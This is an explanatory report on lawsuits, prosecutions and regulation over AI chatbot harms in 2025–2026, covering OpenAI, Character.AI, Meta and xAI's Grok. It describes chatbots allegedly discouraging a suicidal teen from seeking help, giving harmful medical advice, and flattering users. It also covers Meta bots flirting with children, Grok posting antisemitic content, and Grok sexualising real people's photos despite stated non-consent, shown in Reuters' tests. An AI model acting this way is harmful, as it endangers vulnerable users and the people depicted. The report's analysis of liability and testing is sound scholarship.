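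New lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI officials responsible for public relations, including Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, overruled the safety team's recommendation to report the account, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. If the plaintiffs can prove it, the company will find it harder to present its decision not to report the account as a careful judgment about risk.

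A broad duty to report would also have drawbacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a service has 800 million users, 80 of whom are planning an attack. A detector finds 72 of them but also wrongly flags one in 100,000 other users, or about 8,000 people. Fewer than 1% of the flagged users would be dangerous. Human reviewers could remove many of the false alarms, but police would still question some people who had only written a thriller or vented their anger, and other users might stop confiding in the chatbot. If the duty applied only to companies that know about a threat, companies could also have an incentive to look less carefully. Courts could reduce that incentive by asking what a reasonable developer would have noticed.

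A court can act quickly when a threat is specific. In April 2026 a woman asked a San Francisco judge to protect her from a former boyfriend who, she said, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it had suspended his account the day before she sued, when it first learned of the situation. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reported that the judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give his chat logs to her lawyers within days. Obeying the order cost OpenAI almost nothing because it concerned one known person and one account.

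### Medical advice

In two suits from 2026, users or their parents say the users trusted ChatGPT about their health. In July a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in California. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he therefore put off seeing a doctor until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the arteries in the lungs. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* summarises his claims. If he is right, the appeal to his faith may have made the advice harder to question.

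In the October suit, over the tapering schedule for a woman's epilepsy medicine, her parents make a different argument. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence, Law360 reported. Courts sometimes treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, which could leave the parents less to prove about what a careful developer would have done. But they would first have to persuade a judge that a licensing law written for people applies to a company whose software answers questions.

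OpenAI can point out that it has long told users in its terms not to rely on ChatGPT in place of professional advice. In October 2025 it restated its ban on using its services for tailored medical advice without a licensed professional. Then in January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, and said that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI says the feature is not meant for diagnosis or treatment, but a jury may give that short warning little weight when the company also invites users to share their records.

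### Why causation differs

California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in causing the harm. The conduct doesn't have to be the only cause, but it usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it. Each kind of case therefore needs evidence about what would have happened if the chatbot had behaved differently, and that evidence is easiest to find in the medical cases.

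Doctors know roughly how a medicine or a delay changes a patient's chances. Experts can use that knowledge to estimate the probability that the bad advice caused the injury:

PC = (RR − 1) / RR

PC is the probability of causation, and RR is the relative risk, meaning the patient's risk after following the advice divided by the risk without it. In an invented example, a patient's chance of a fatal seizure in the next year was 1 in 1,000 on the old dose and 5 in 1,000 on the chatbot's schedule. RR is then 5 and PC is 80%, well above the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. If the schedule had raised the risk only to 1.5 in 1,000, PC would be 33% and the family would probably lose unless it had other evidence.

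The plaintiff also has to prove that the patient followed the advice. Chat logs and pharmacy records may show this when the patient has died. The pastor can testify himself that he would have gone to hospital sooner without the advice, though OpenAI can question whether earlier treatment would have prevented the embolism.

No comparable relative risk exists for suicide after talking to a chatbot. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, or 1.2 million of about 800 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them will die by suicide even if every reply is perfect. Comparing users with other people would not help much, because a person may turn to the chatbot when already suicidal, so families have to argue from the conversations. Their best evidence is a moment when the person was hesitating and the chatbot discouraged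 them from seeking help, as the Raines allege. Ayanian expects the negligence and wrongful death claims to depend heavily on facts like these.

In the shooting cases, the plaintiffs may have to prove a longer chain of events. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a report from OpenAI had a 90% chance of reaching the right officer, that the officer then had a 60% chance of finding grounds to act, and that action had a 50% chance of preventing the attack. The report would have had only a 27% chance of saving the victims. In Tumbler Ridge, police had already visited the shooter's home over mental health concerns. A warning about guns might have alarmed officers who knew that history, or might have told them little new. Plaintiffs who claim that ChatGPT encouraged or helped an attacker don't have to prove this chain, but they have to prove that the attacker would not have gone ahead without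 that encouragement or help.

### What the companies changed

The companies made most of their larger changes for minors and people in crisis after the suits had begun, although a few came earlier.

| Date | Change | Nearest lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a helpline pop-up and stricter treatment of minors | Same week as Garcia |
| December 2024 | Character.AI introduces a separate model for under-18s | Days after a second suit, in Texas |
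| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI adds reminders to take breaks | Weeks before Raine |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5, with better handling of mental health emergencies | Weeks before Raine |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | About five weeks after Raine |
| October 2025 | OpenAI updates GPT-5's responses to people in distress | After Raine, before the seven November suits |
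| 25 November 2025 | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors takes effect | 13 months after Garcia |
| January 2026 | OpenAI begins using age prediction in ChatGPT | After the November suits |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Ten days after the coordination order |

Character.AI first tried to make its chats safer for teenagers, then announced on 29 October 2025 that it would soon ban under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters. They would still be able to make videos and stories with the characters. The company limited them to two hours of chat a day until the ban took effect and promised better age checks. By the company's own account, minors made up less than 10% of its users, so the ban applied to a small part of its audience, but the part most likely to bring a wrongful death suit. Teenagers who pass as adults can still use the chat,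 and the company doesn't seem to have published figures on how many do.

OpenAI's parental controls let a parent link a teenager's account to their own, set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and turn off features such as memory. Parents may also receive an alert if reviewers think the teenager is in acute distress. The Raines had asked the court to make OpenAI add parental controls, verify users' ages and automatically end conversations about self-harm. The parental controls work only if the teenager agrees to link the account and doesn't open another. OpenAI's age prediction covers some of those cases by estimating from a person's use whether they are under 18 and applying stricter settings if so. Adults misjudged as under 18 have to prove their age, a form of over-refusal the company had avoided until then.

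GPT-4o was harder to withdraw. In April 2025, before any of these suits, OpenAI reversed an update that had made the model overly flattering. It removed GPT-4o altogether when it launched GPT-5 that August, but restored it for paying customers within days because many of them protested. By January 2026, when OpenAI announced the final retirement, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The litigation may have hastened the decision, but the shrinking audience also meant that retiring the model would upset far fewer customers.

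The lawsuits were only one source of pressure on the two companies. Regulators and senators were investigating chatbots in the same months, and OpenAI says it was already working on some of the changes. After Tumbler Ridge, publicity and pressure from the Canadian government led OpenAI to act sooner than the federal litigation did. Later in February 2026, OpenAI told Canadian ministers that it had loosened its criteria for reporting users to the police and that the new criteria would have led it to report the shooter's account. The seven families sued two months later.

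OpenAI has published some measurements of how its models handle crises. When it launched GPT-5, it said the model gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o. It worked with more than 170 clinicians on the October update, and they found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. In a separate automated test, 91% of the updated model's answers met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the previous GPT-5 model.

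Those are large improvements, though OpenAI wrote the standard and chose the conversations. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable. The 9% is a failure rate on deliberately hard cases, so a court can't use it to estimate how often real users receive a dangerous reply. Nobody has shown how many injuries the changes prevented.

One recent suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father said that ChatGPT had made his son believe a person of his character was bound to suffer. The family alleges, according to the San Francisco Focal, that Mathias told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts in late March and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. By then OpenAI had offered parental controls for six months, had been introducing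 age prediction for two, and had retired GPT-4o about six weeks earlier. Tech Justice Law, which represents the family, describes the coordinated litigation as a challenge to GPT-4o's design. But the family will probably need evidence about GPT-4o's successor to prove a defect in the model Mathias was using in his last weeks.

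## 2025 to 2026: sexual content involving minors and hateful output

A prosecutor in a case about sexual images of children does not have to prove that a chatbot's output caused an injury, unlike the families in the suits over deaths. In most countries it is a crime merely to make, keep or share such an image, and a warning in the terms of use does not change that. In the United States, Section 230 does not protect developers from federal criminal charges. Sexual content involving minors is therefore the one common kind of harmful output for which someone at a developer could go to prison.

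### Images, text and the criminal law

US law is strictest when an image involves a real child. Federal law treats a photograph of an identifiable child altered to show sexually explicit conduct as child pornography, which is illegal to knowingly share or possess. Images of children who do not exist are harder to prosecute, because the Supreme Court struck down a ban on them in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). Congress responded with section 1466A, which covers computer-generated images only if they are legally obscene, as Traverse Legal's *Is AI-Generated CSAM Illegal?* explains. In *Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, Pfefferkorn (2024) counts these constitutional limits among the main difficulties for law enforcement.

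Prosecutors charged Steven Anderegg, a Wisconsin man, over obscene images he allegedly made with an image model. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed the possession charge, because an old precedent protects private possession of obscene material at home, but let the production and distribution charges proceed. That precedent offers little protection to a company that creates images on its servers and sends them to customers.

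Text carries less risk for US developers. The federal definition of child pornography covers only visual depictions, so it would not have applied to the AI Dungeon stories of 2021. Prosecutors can still bring obscenity charges over written stories, and a Pennsylvania woman pleaded guilty in such a case in 2008. Knowingly sending obscene material to a child under 16 is also a federal crime.

British law goes further. It treats a realistic generated image much like a photograph, and the only test is whether the image is indecent, which doesn't require a sexual act. It also bans the possession of some drawings and cartoons, and its obscenity law extends to text. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program or service made or adapted for creating abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, and managers who consent to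 a company's offence commit it too. The government says in its factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (UK government, 2026), that the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" and is aimed at offenders who optimise models for abuse. The offence had not come into force by August 2026.

In the European Union, a 2011 directive requires member states to punish realistic sexual images of minors even when no real child was involved. The directive covers only visual material and leaves text to national law. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), written by prosecutors, legal scholars and computer scientists, applies German law to invented scenarios. It concludes that the user who requests an image is normally the main offender, but that the people responsible for the model may be liable for assisting. German law cannot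 convict a company of a crime, so the risk falls on individuals, such as a company's legal representative or a researcher who publishes a model.

Those individuals must have acted with at least conditional intent, meaning roughly that they recognised the danger and accepted it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think the assessment may depend on the quality of the content moderation, the purpose of the model and whether the service helps users share what they make. US and British prosecutors also generally have to show some form of knowledge. A developer with good safeguards is therefore unlikely to face charges over an occasional failure, but the risk grows if it learns of a pattern of failures and carries on.

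### Duties to report and remove

US providers that become aware of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), though they do not have to search for it. Since 2024, large providers that knowingly and wilfully fail to report have faced fines of up to $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for later ones. OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 a year earlier. The increase may reflect more users, new image features and better detection as well as more abuse.

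The Take It Down Act, a 2025 US law, covers intimate images of adults as well as children. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images, including generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Britain's Online Safety Act requires services to take proportionate measures to keep illegal images away from users and to remove them swiftly. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services.

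These platform laws apply unevenly to chatbots. Katten's *Ofcom's Investigations into AI Platforms* explains that the British Act treats a generated image on a social network like any other user post. The Act does not cover a chatbot that talks to one user at a time, does not search multiple websites and cannot produce pornography. A developer that connects its model to a social network also takes on the network's duties.

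### Why developers cannot fully test

Laws against possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM) hinder red teaming, because a tester who gets a model to produce an abuse image has created illegal material. OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) says that red teaming with CSAM, even simulated CSAM, is illegal in the United States and that this makes safeguards harder to validate. That may overstate the law on images of wholly imaginary children, but a tester can't know in advance what the model will generate.

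In *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that red teams work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but testers there could still face federal charges. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states to protect companies acting in good faith in a similar way, which would also leave them open to federal charges. Pfefferkorn wants Congress to pass a narrow federal safe harbour.

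Developers can use lawful substitutes. They can remove abuse images from the training data. They can also test separately whether a model will undress adults in images and whether it can draw realistic children, because a model that can do both may be able to combine them. The Tech Coalition's *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, guidance from an industry group, recommends copying offenders' real methods as far as the law allows.

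These substitutes can't measure how often the finished product would fail. Suppose testers could legally make 3,000 attempts and saw no failures. A standard rule of thumb (three divided by the number of attempts) would give them 95% confidence that the failure rate was below 1 in 1,000. A service that receives 10,000 such requests a day could still produce almost ten abuse images daily. A developer without the legal right to make those attempts has to infer the failure rate from adult images or wait for reports from the public.

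Britain has begun to remove this obstacle. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, told the House of Lords in November 2025 that testers risked prosecution for images they made while testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). Ministers argued that without testing, developers "cannot identify when safeguards fail". The government planned to authorise developers and charities to run these tests, including the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes abuse images. Reports of AI-generated material rose from 199 in 2024 to 426 in 2025, according to the charity's figures cited in the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*.

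The power took effect on 29 June 2026. It lets ministers create defences for authorised testers to offences listed in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. These include publishing obscene articles and creating fake intimate images of adults, so an authorised tester could examine text and adult deepfakes as well. But the power protects nobody until ministers make regulations and authorise particular testers under them, and it does not require anyone to test. The BBC reported in *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* that some campaigners said more was needed when the government announced the plan.

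### Meta's written rules

At Meta, the problem was text that the company's own rules allowed. Reuters revealed the rules on 14 August 2025. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots, according to the passage Willison (2025) quotes. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

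Meta's rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", as Axios quoted them in *Meta chatbot flirting with children requires investigation, senator says* (2025). One example let it praise the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. The rules did prohibit describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had deliberately set a limit. They also let chatbots give false medical information and help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, according to The Guardian's *Meta faces backlash over AI policy* (2025).

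Meta confirmed that the document was genuine but said that the examples involving children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them only after Reuters asked about them, three months after the letter from 28 attorneys general. Senator Josh Hawley criticized the timing in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids* (Hawley, 2025) and told Meta to preserve its records for Congress. The musician Neil Young also left Facebook. Four days after Hawley's letter, another US Senate letter (2025) pointed out that nobody outside the company knew what the revisions covered.

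Meta then changed the product as well as the document. In late August it said it was training its chatbots not to flirt or discuss self-harm with teenagers. In January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version.

The written rules matter legally because they are evidence of what Meta knew. Meta could not easily blame imperfect technology, as developers usually can when a chatbot flirts with a child, because its lawyers had classed such replies as acceptable. Graders following the rules in post-training would also have marked those replies as acceptable, which could have made the model more likely to produce them. In Reuters' *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek of Stanford Law School distinguished between a company letting a user post troubling material and producing it itself.

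The document does not show how often Meta's chatbots talked to children this way. Romantic text that is not explicit would rarely be criminal, so the consequences for Meta were political and civil. If written rules become evidence against the company that wrote them, other companies may prefer to leave the hard cases vague. Willison, a software developer, found parts of the document nasty but wanted more such documents published. He called them some of the best available guides to how these systems can be expected to behave.

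### Grok and the posts of July 2025

Meta, which sells advertising to companies that dislike scandal, backed down within days. xAI, founded by Elon Musk, is a harder test of whether backlash changes behaviour. It marketed Grok as a chatbot that would answer questions that other chatbots refused. Since March 2025 it had owned X, where Grok replies to users in public.

On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-white hatred. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real political commentator. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text. Four days later, xAI apologised and blamed an update to the instructions given to the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The updated instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"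 and told it to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it responded to hateful posts with hateful replies.

Tay had failed in much the same way nine years earlier, after users taught it to imitate them. xAI also had a more recent warning in May 2025, less than two months before the July update, when Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to the system prompt and promised stricter review of such changes.

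The commercial damage was brief. A Turkish court restricted some of Grok's posts, though mainly for insulting the president. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the Hitler posts, and on 14 July xAI won one of the Defense Department's contracts. Wired reported that xAI lost its place in a planned deal with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, but that the White House later told the agency to bring it back. In September the agency announced that federal departments could use Grok for 18 months at 42 cents each. At that price, xAI had lost access and prestige by being dropped, but hardly any revenue.

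### Undressing real people

In late December 2025, X made it easy to alter photographs with Grok. A user could reply to someone else's picture and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini or remove their clothes, and Grok would post the result publicly. Some of the people pictured were children. xAI had been selling sexual content as a feature since the summer, when Grok's image generator began offering a "spicy" mode.

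The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued. It took a random sample of 20,000 images from about 4.6 million that Grok posted on X in 11 days, and used an AI classifier with human checks to find sexualised ones. About 65% qualified, which implies 3 million in total. The sample contained 101 that appeared to show children:

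101 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 23,000

Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, writes that users generated at least 23,000 CSAM images, but the method does not support so firm a claim. The number is a central estimate, and the group counted images showing revealing clothes, such as bikinis, as sexualised. Many such images would probably not meet the US definition of child pornography, though more might count as indecent in Britain. The group also did not examine the original photographs, so it could not tell how many people had consented.

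The New York Times counted more narrowly and estimated 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Thompson (2026), in *Musk's SpaceX Slapped With Lawsuits Over Explosion of Sick Images*, attributes that figure to the newspaper along with "at least 65" sexualised images of children. The figure of 65 is hard to reconcile with 23,000 and may be a confusion with the campaign group's 65%. AI Forensics, a European research group, looked at 20,000 images from the last week of December and found about 2% showed people who seemed to be 18 or younger, not all of them sexualised. All three counts cover public posts on X and exclude images people made privately in the Grok app.

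Legal limits on testing do not explain this failure, because testers could have lawfully asked Grok to undress consenting adults and seen that it complied. If about one edit in 200 produced a sexualised image of a child, 1,000 ordinary requests would also have turned up about five, although the rate before the craze was surely lower. The Pixel Envy blog post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports Pfefferkorn's call for a safe harbour but expresses doubt that xAI has much interest in making its model safer.

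X tightened the feature in stages. It first put the responsibility on users, warning in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would be treated like someone who had uploaded it (Indonesia Tribune, *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes*, 2026). On 9 January X limited image requests in public replies to paying subscribers, though others could still use the separate app. The British prime minister's office complained that this had turned making unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X said it had stopped all users on the network, including paying subscribers, from using Grok to edit real people into revealing clothes.

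The last restriction only partly worked. Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and colleagues and told it the people shown did not consent. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit material was still on the platform.

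### The investigations and suits

Governments reacted far more strongly than they had in July.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10 January onwards | Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines | Blocked Grok, and restored it within about three weeks after promises from X |
| 12 January | Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened an investigation of X |
| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation of xAI, then demanded that it stop |
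| 15 January | Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children | Sued xAI over sexualised images of her, one allegedly made from a photograph taken when she was 14 |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation of X under the DSA |
| 3 February | Paris prosecutors | Searched X's offices as part of an earlier investigation they had widened to cover Grok |
| February | UK and Irish privacy regulators | Opened investigations |
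| March | Three Tennessee teenagers; the city of Baltimore | Sued xAI separately |
| March | Amsterdam District Court | Ordered xAI to stop making such images in the Netherlands or pay €100,000 a day |
| 23 November | Oregon and Virginia | Sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February |

Ofcom's investigation of X has moved slowly. The regulator called X's January restrictions a "welcome development" but kept investigating, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. In February and March its researchers used their own accounts and devices to test how X and Grok behaved (Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications announced a behavioural audit of X and Grok* records the plan). During the tests they found that unverified accounts could sometimes see pornography on X, which X fixed at once. In October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, but it still had not reached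 provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It could fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European investigation was also still open when Vergnolle wrote on 3 December. She argues that if regulators cannot enforce existing law in a case about child abuse images, they have little hope of enforcing it against more contested content. That same week, the EU's new ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. The EU had fined X €120 million in December 2025 after a two-year investigation, but for breaking transparency rules. The US government has since joined Musk's attempt to overturn that fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. If the Grok investigation also takes two years, a decision would come in early 2028.

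Oregon and Virginia are using consumer protection law, so they do not have to prove that any image was criminal. They allege that the company knew Grok lacked necessary safeguards and misled the public about safety. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said the missing safeguards were "considered a feature, not a bug" and pointed to the spicy mode. His argument resembles the one against Meta, except that his evidence of what the company knew is a feature it marketed rather than an internal document. X responded that people who made the images had broken its terms of use, Thompson reported. It had given a similar answer in January. Several more states are investigating.

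### Who made Grok pay

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined xAI, X or SpaceX over the images. One explanation is that the users, investors and government customers who could have punished the company soonest did not mind. Grok posted about 312,000 images in the nine days before the craze took off and 4.4 million in the next nine, so use rose about fourteenfold during the scandal. On 6 January, amid heavy news coverage of the images, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion. Six days later, on the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the US defense secretary said that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks.

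Investors' later enthusiasm is weaker evidence, because people buying a rocket and satellite company might dislike Grok and still want the shares. SpaceX, with Musk as chief executive, began a share offering by filing its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 20 May. The company expected to raise $75 billion, which would make the offering the largest in history, according to Law360's *SpaceX Launches Plans For Massive $75B IPO*. When Senator Elizabeth Warren asked regulators to delay the offering, Law360's *Warren Asks SEC To Delay SpaceX IPO Over 'Troubling' Risks* reported concerns about gaps in the company's books and protection for investors.

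The other explanation is that the penalties are late. Oregon and Virginia took ten months to sue, and regulators in London and Brussels have not yet decided on the largest possible penalties. Delay weakens deterrence even if the penalty eventually comes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that executives see a 30% chance of a $300 million fine in two years and discount future costs at 10% a year. The fine then counts for about $74 million when they decide whether to launch. A developer that ignores the harm to the people in the pictures would consider a feature worth releasing if it brought in more than that.

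The January timetable supports a narrower version of the second view. X first blamed users, then charged for the feature. It restricted the feature for everyone only after two countries had blocked Grok and Britain had opened an investigation. The blocks threatened X with an immediate loss of users. Two weeks of public anger had achieved much less. Official pressure therefore probably changed xAI's behaviour, but only after release, and Reuters' tests show that the change was incomplete.

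The Hitler posts are much less likely to lead to legal costs later. The US Constitution protects most hateful speech, so American victims of a slur seldom have a case. Some European countries punish it, and in November 2025 French prosecutors added Holocaust denial by Grok to their investigation of X. In the United States, only customers and investors could penalize xAI, and one customer, the federal government, was buying from it again within a week.

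## 2025 to 2026: regulators, state attorneys general and new statutes

Ten US states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, at least partly for deception, a claim that can succeed without proof of injury. Legislators have also passed AI-specific laws, several of which penalise a company for failing to publish a safety plan, even if its product does no harm.

### How a deception claim works

The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI begins by quoting the company's public statements about safety. It cites a social media post stating that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and the company's description of safety as "core to our mission".

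They then need evidence that the company knew otherwise. Florida cites former employees' accounts of hurried testing and OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes. Florida also has to show that the statement would probably mislead a consumer "acting reasonably in the circumstances", to that consumer's detriment. If it does, a court can order the company to stop and impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. A violation is wilful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so the evidence of knowledge matters most for the penalty.

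Florida also sued for negligence and defective design, and for those claims it must prove that OpenAI's conduct caused damage in the state. The deception claim requires much less of that proof. Suppose a mother lets her son open an account after reading a misleading statement that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers. She was misled whether or not he came to harm, and showing that he had other troubles wouldn't help OpenAI. The claim also concerns the company's advertising rather than the chatbot's replies. Section 230 doesn't cover a company's own statements, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertisements.

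Causation becomes an issue again if the state asks for compensation, because a court then has to determine what consumers lost. OpenAI can also argue that "core to our mission" is an aspiration that nobody takes as a guarantee, and that a product that "helps" keep teenagers safe may still not protect all of them. It can also cite its warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, which helped it defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit.

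A 2024 case in Texas concerned advertising claims and did not depend on any injury to a patient. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI system that summarised patients' records, and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000. The state's attorney general concluded that this figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, but agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

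The size of a penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Suppose OpenAI had run 500 misleading advertisements that a million Floridians saw (both figures are invented). At $10,000 per violation, it would owe $5 million if the court counted advertisements and $10 billion if it counted people who saw them.

### The cases against Meta

The states had recently used this approach against Meta. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that the company had broken the state's Unfair Practices Act by misleading people about the safety of Facebook and Instagram for children, and set penalties of $375 million. At the state's maximum of $5,000 per violation, that means at least 75,000 violations. The New Mexico Department of Justice later gave a total of $942 million, which presumably includes money from the state's separate public nuisance claim, which the jury did not decide.

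A day after the New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a private suit and awarded a young woman $6 million. Her lawyers had to persuade the jurors that the apps were a substantial factor in her mental health problems. New Mexico did not have to prove what caused any one child's injuries, and the jury there imposed a penalty more than 60 times as large.

In August, Meta settled with nearly every state during another trial. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) puts the settlement at $18 billion, while Law360 reported up to $17.1 billion for the states; the two figures may cover different parts of the deal. Meta also agreed to stronger protections for children and quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar ones. It had a commercial reason to urge this, because teenagers who dislike the restrictions can move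 to an app without them.

The Meta litigation was also slow. Most of the states sued in October 2023 and settled 34 months later. If the suits filed against OpenAI in October 2026 take as long, they will end in August 2029, after the company has replaced its current models several times.

### From letters to lawsuits

The attorneys general first tried persuasion. After the August 2025 letter from 44 of them, 42 wrote again that December to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. They asked the companies to test models before release for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for encouraging delusions, and to let independent auditors publish their findings without the company's approval. Such a letter has no legal force, but a state can later use it as evidence that the company should have known about a danger.

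In September 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, met OpenAI's leaders about the Raine suit and other reports of harm to children. He said afterwards that he was "encouraged" and thought the company was working urgently to make changes, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025).

Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* noted that other states could adapt the complaint to their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

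Suing has also become cheaper for states. In April 2026, Iowa's attorney general asked permission to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI and possibly sue it. *Retention of Special Counsel* (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026) recommended a contingent fee, which the firm earns only if it recovers money. This lets a small state sue a very large company without paying for years of legal work, although a firm paid this way may care more about the size of the settlement than about changes to the product.

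### Florida's suit

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. Four of the lawsuit's ten counts come under the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The others include negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud and public nuisance (unreasonable interference with the community's health or safety).

Florida's evidence of deception mostly concerns the gap between OpenAI's promises and its spending. The company had pledged a fifth of its computing power to a team working on controlling very advanced AI. Florida alleges, citing a New Yorker investigation, that the team received 1% to 2%, much of it on the oldest equipment. The state repeats the allegation that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into a week, and adds that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted longer. It also objects that advertisements showing ChatGPT running a farm or helping with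 healthcare did not mention that the chatbot can be wrong.

Parts of Florida's complaint are weaker. The state relies largely on press reports and on other people's lawsuits, whose allegations no court has tested. It claims that the free version of ChatGPT has no age checks, although OpenAI had begun predicting users' ages in January. Its claim that ChatGPT causes cognitive decline draws on an MIT experiment that recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays, which cannot show lasting damage across a state. This would matter to the claims for damages, though perhaps not to the deception count.

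Florida is asking the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and from collecting data on children under 13 without their parents' consent. It is also seeking penalties and damages, and asking the court to hold Altman personally liable. If the court did hold him liable, executives would have a reason for caution that a fine on the company does not give them.

OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim, and in September a federal judge returned the suit to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would keep minors off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI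 and its chief executive officer* lists the request as still under deliberation. An injunction could cost OpenAI far more than a penalty, because delaying its next model would help its competitors.

### The eight suits of 14 October

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts on the same day. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. With Florida's case, nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. OpenAI cannot combine them before one judge as it did with the private suits in California. A damaging document that emerges in one court may also help the other states.

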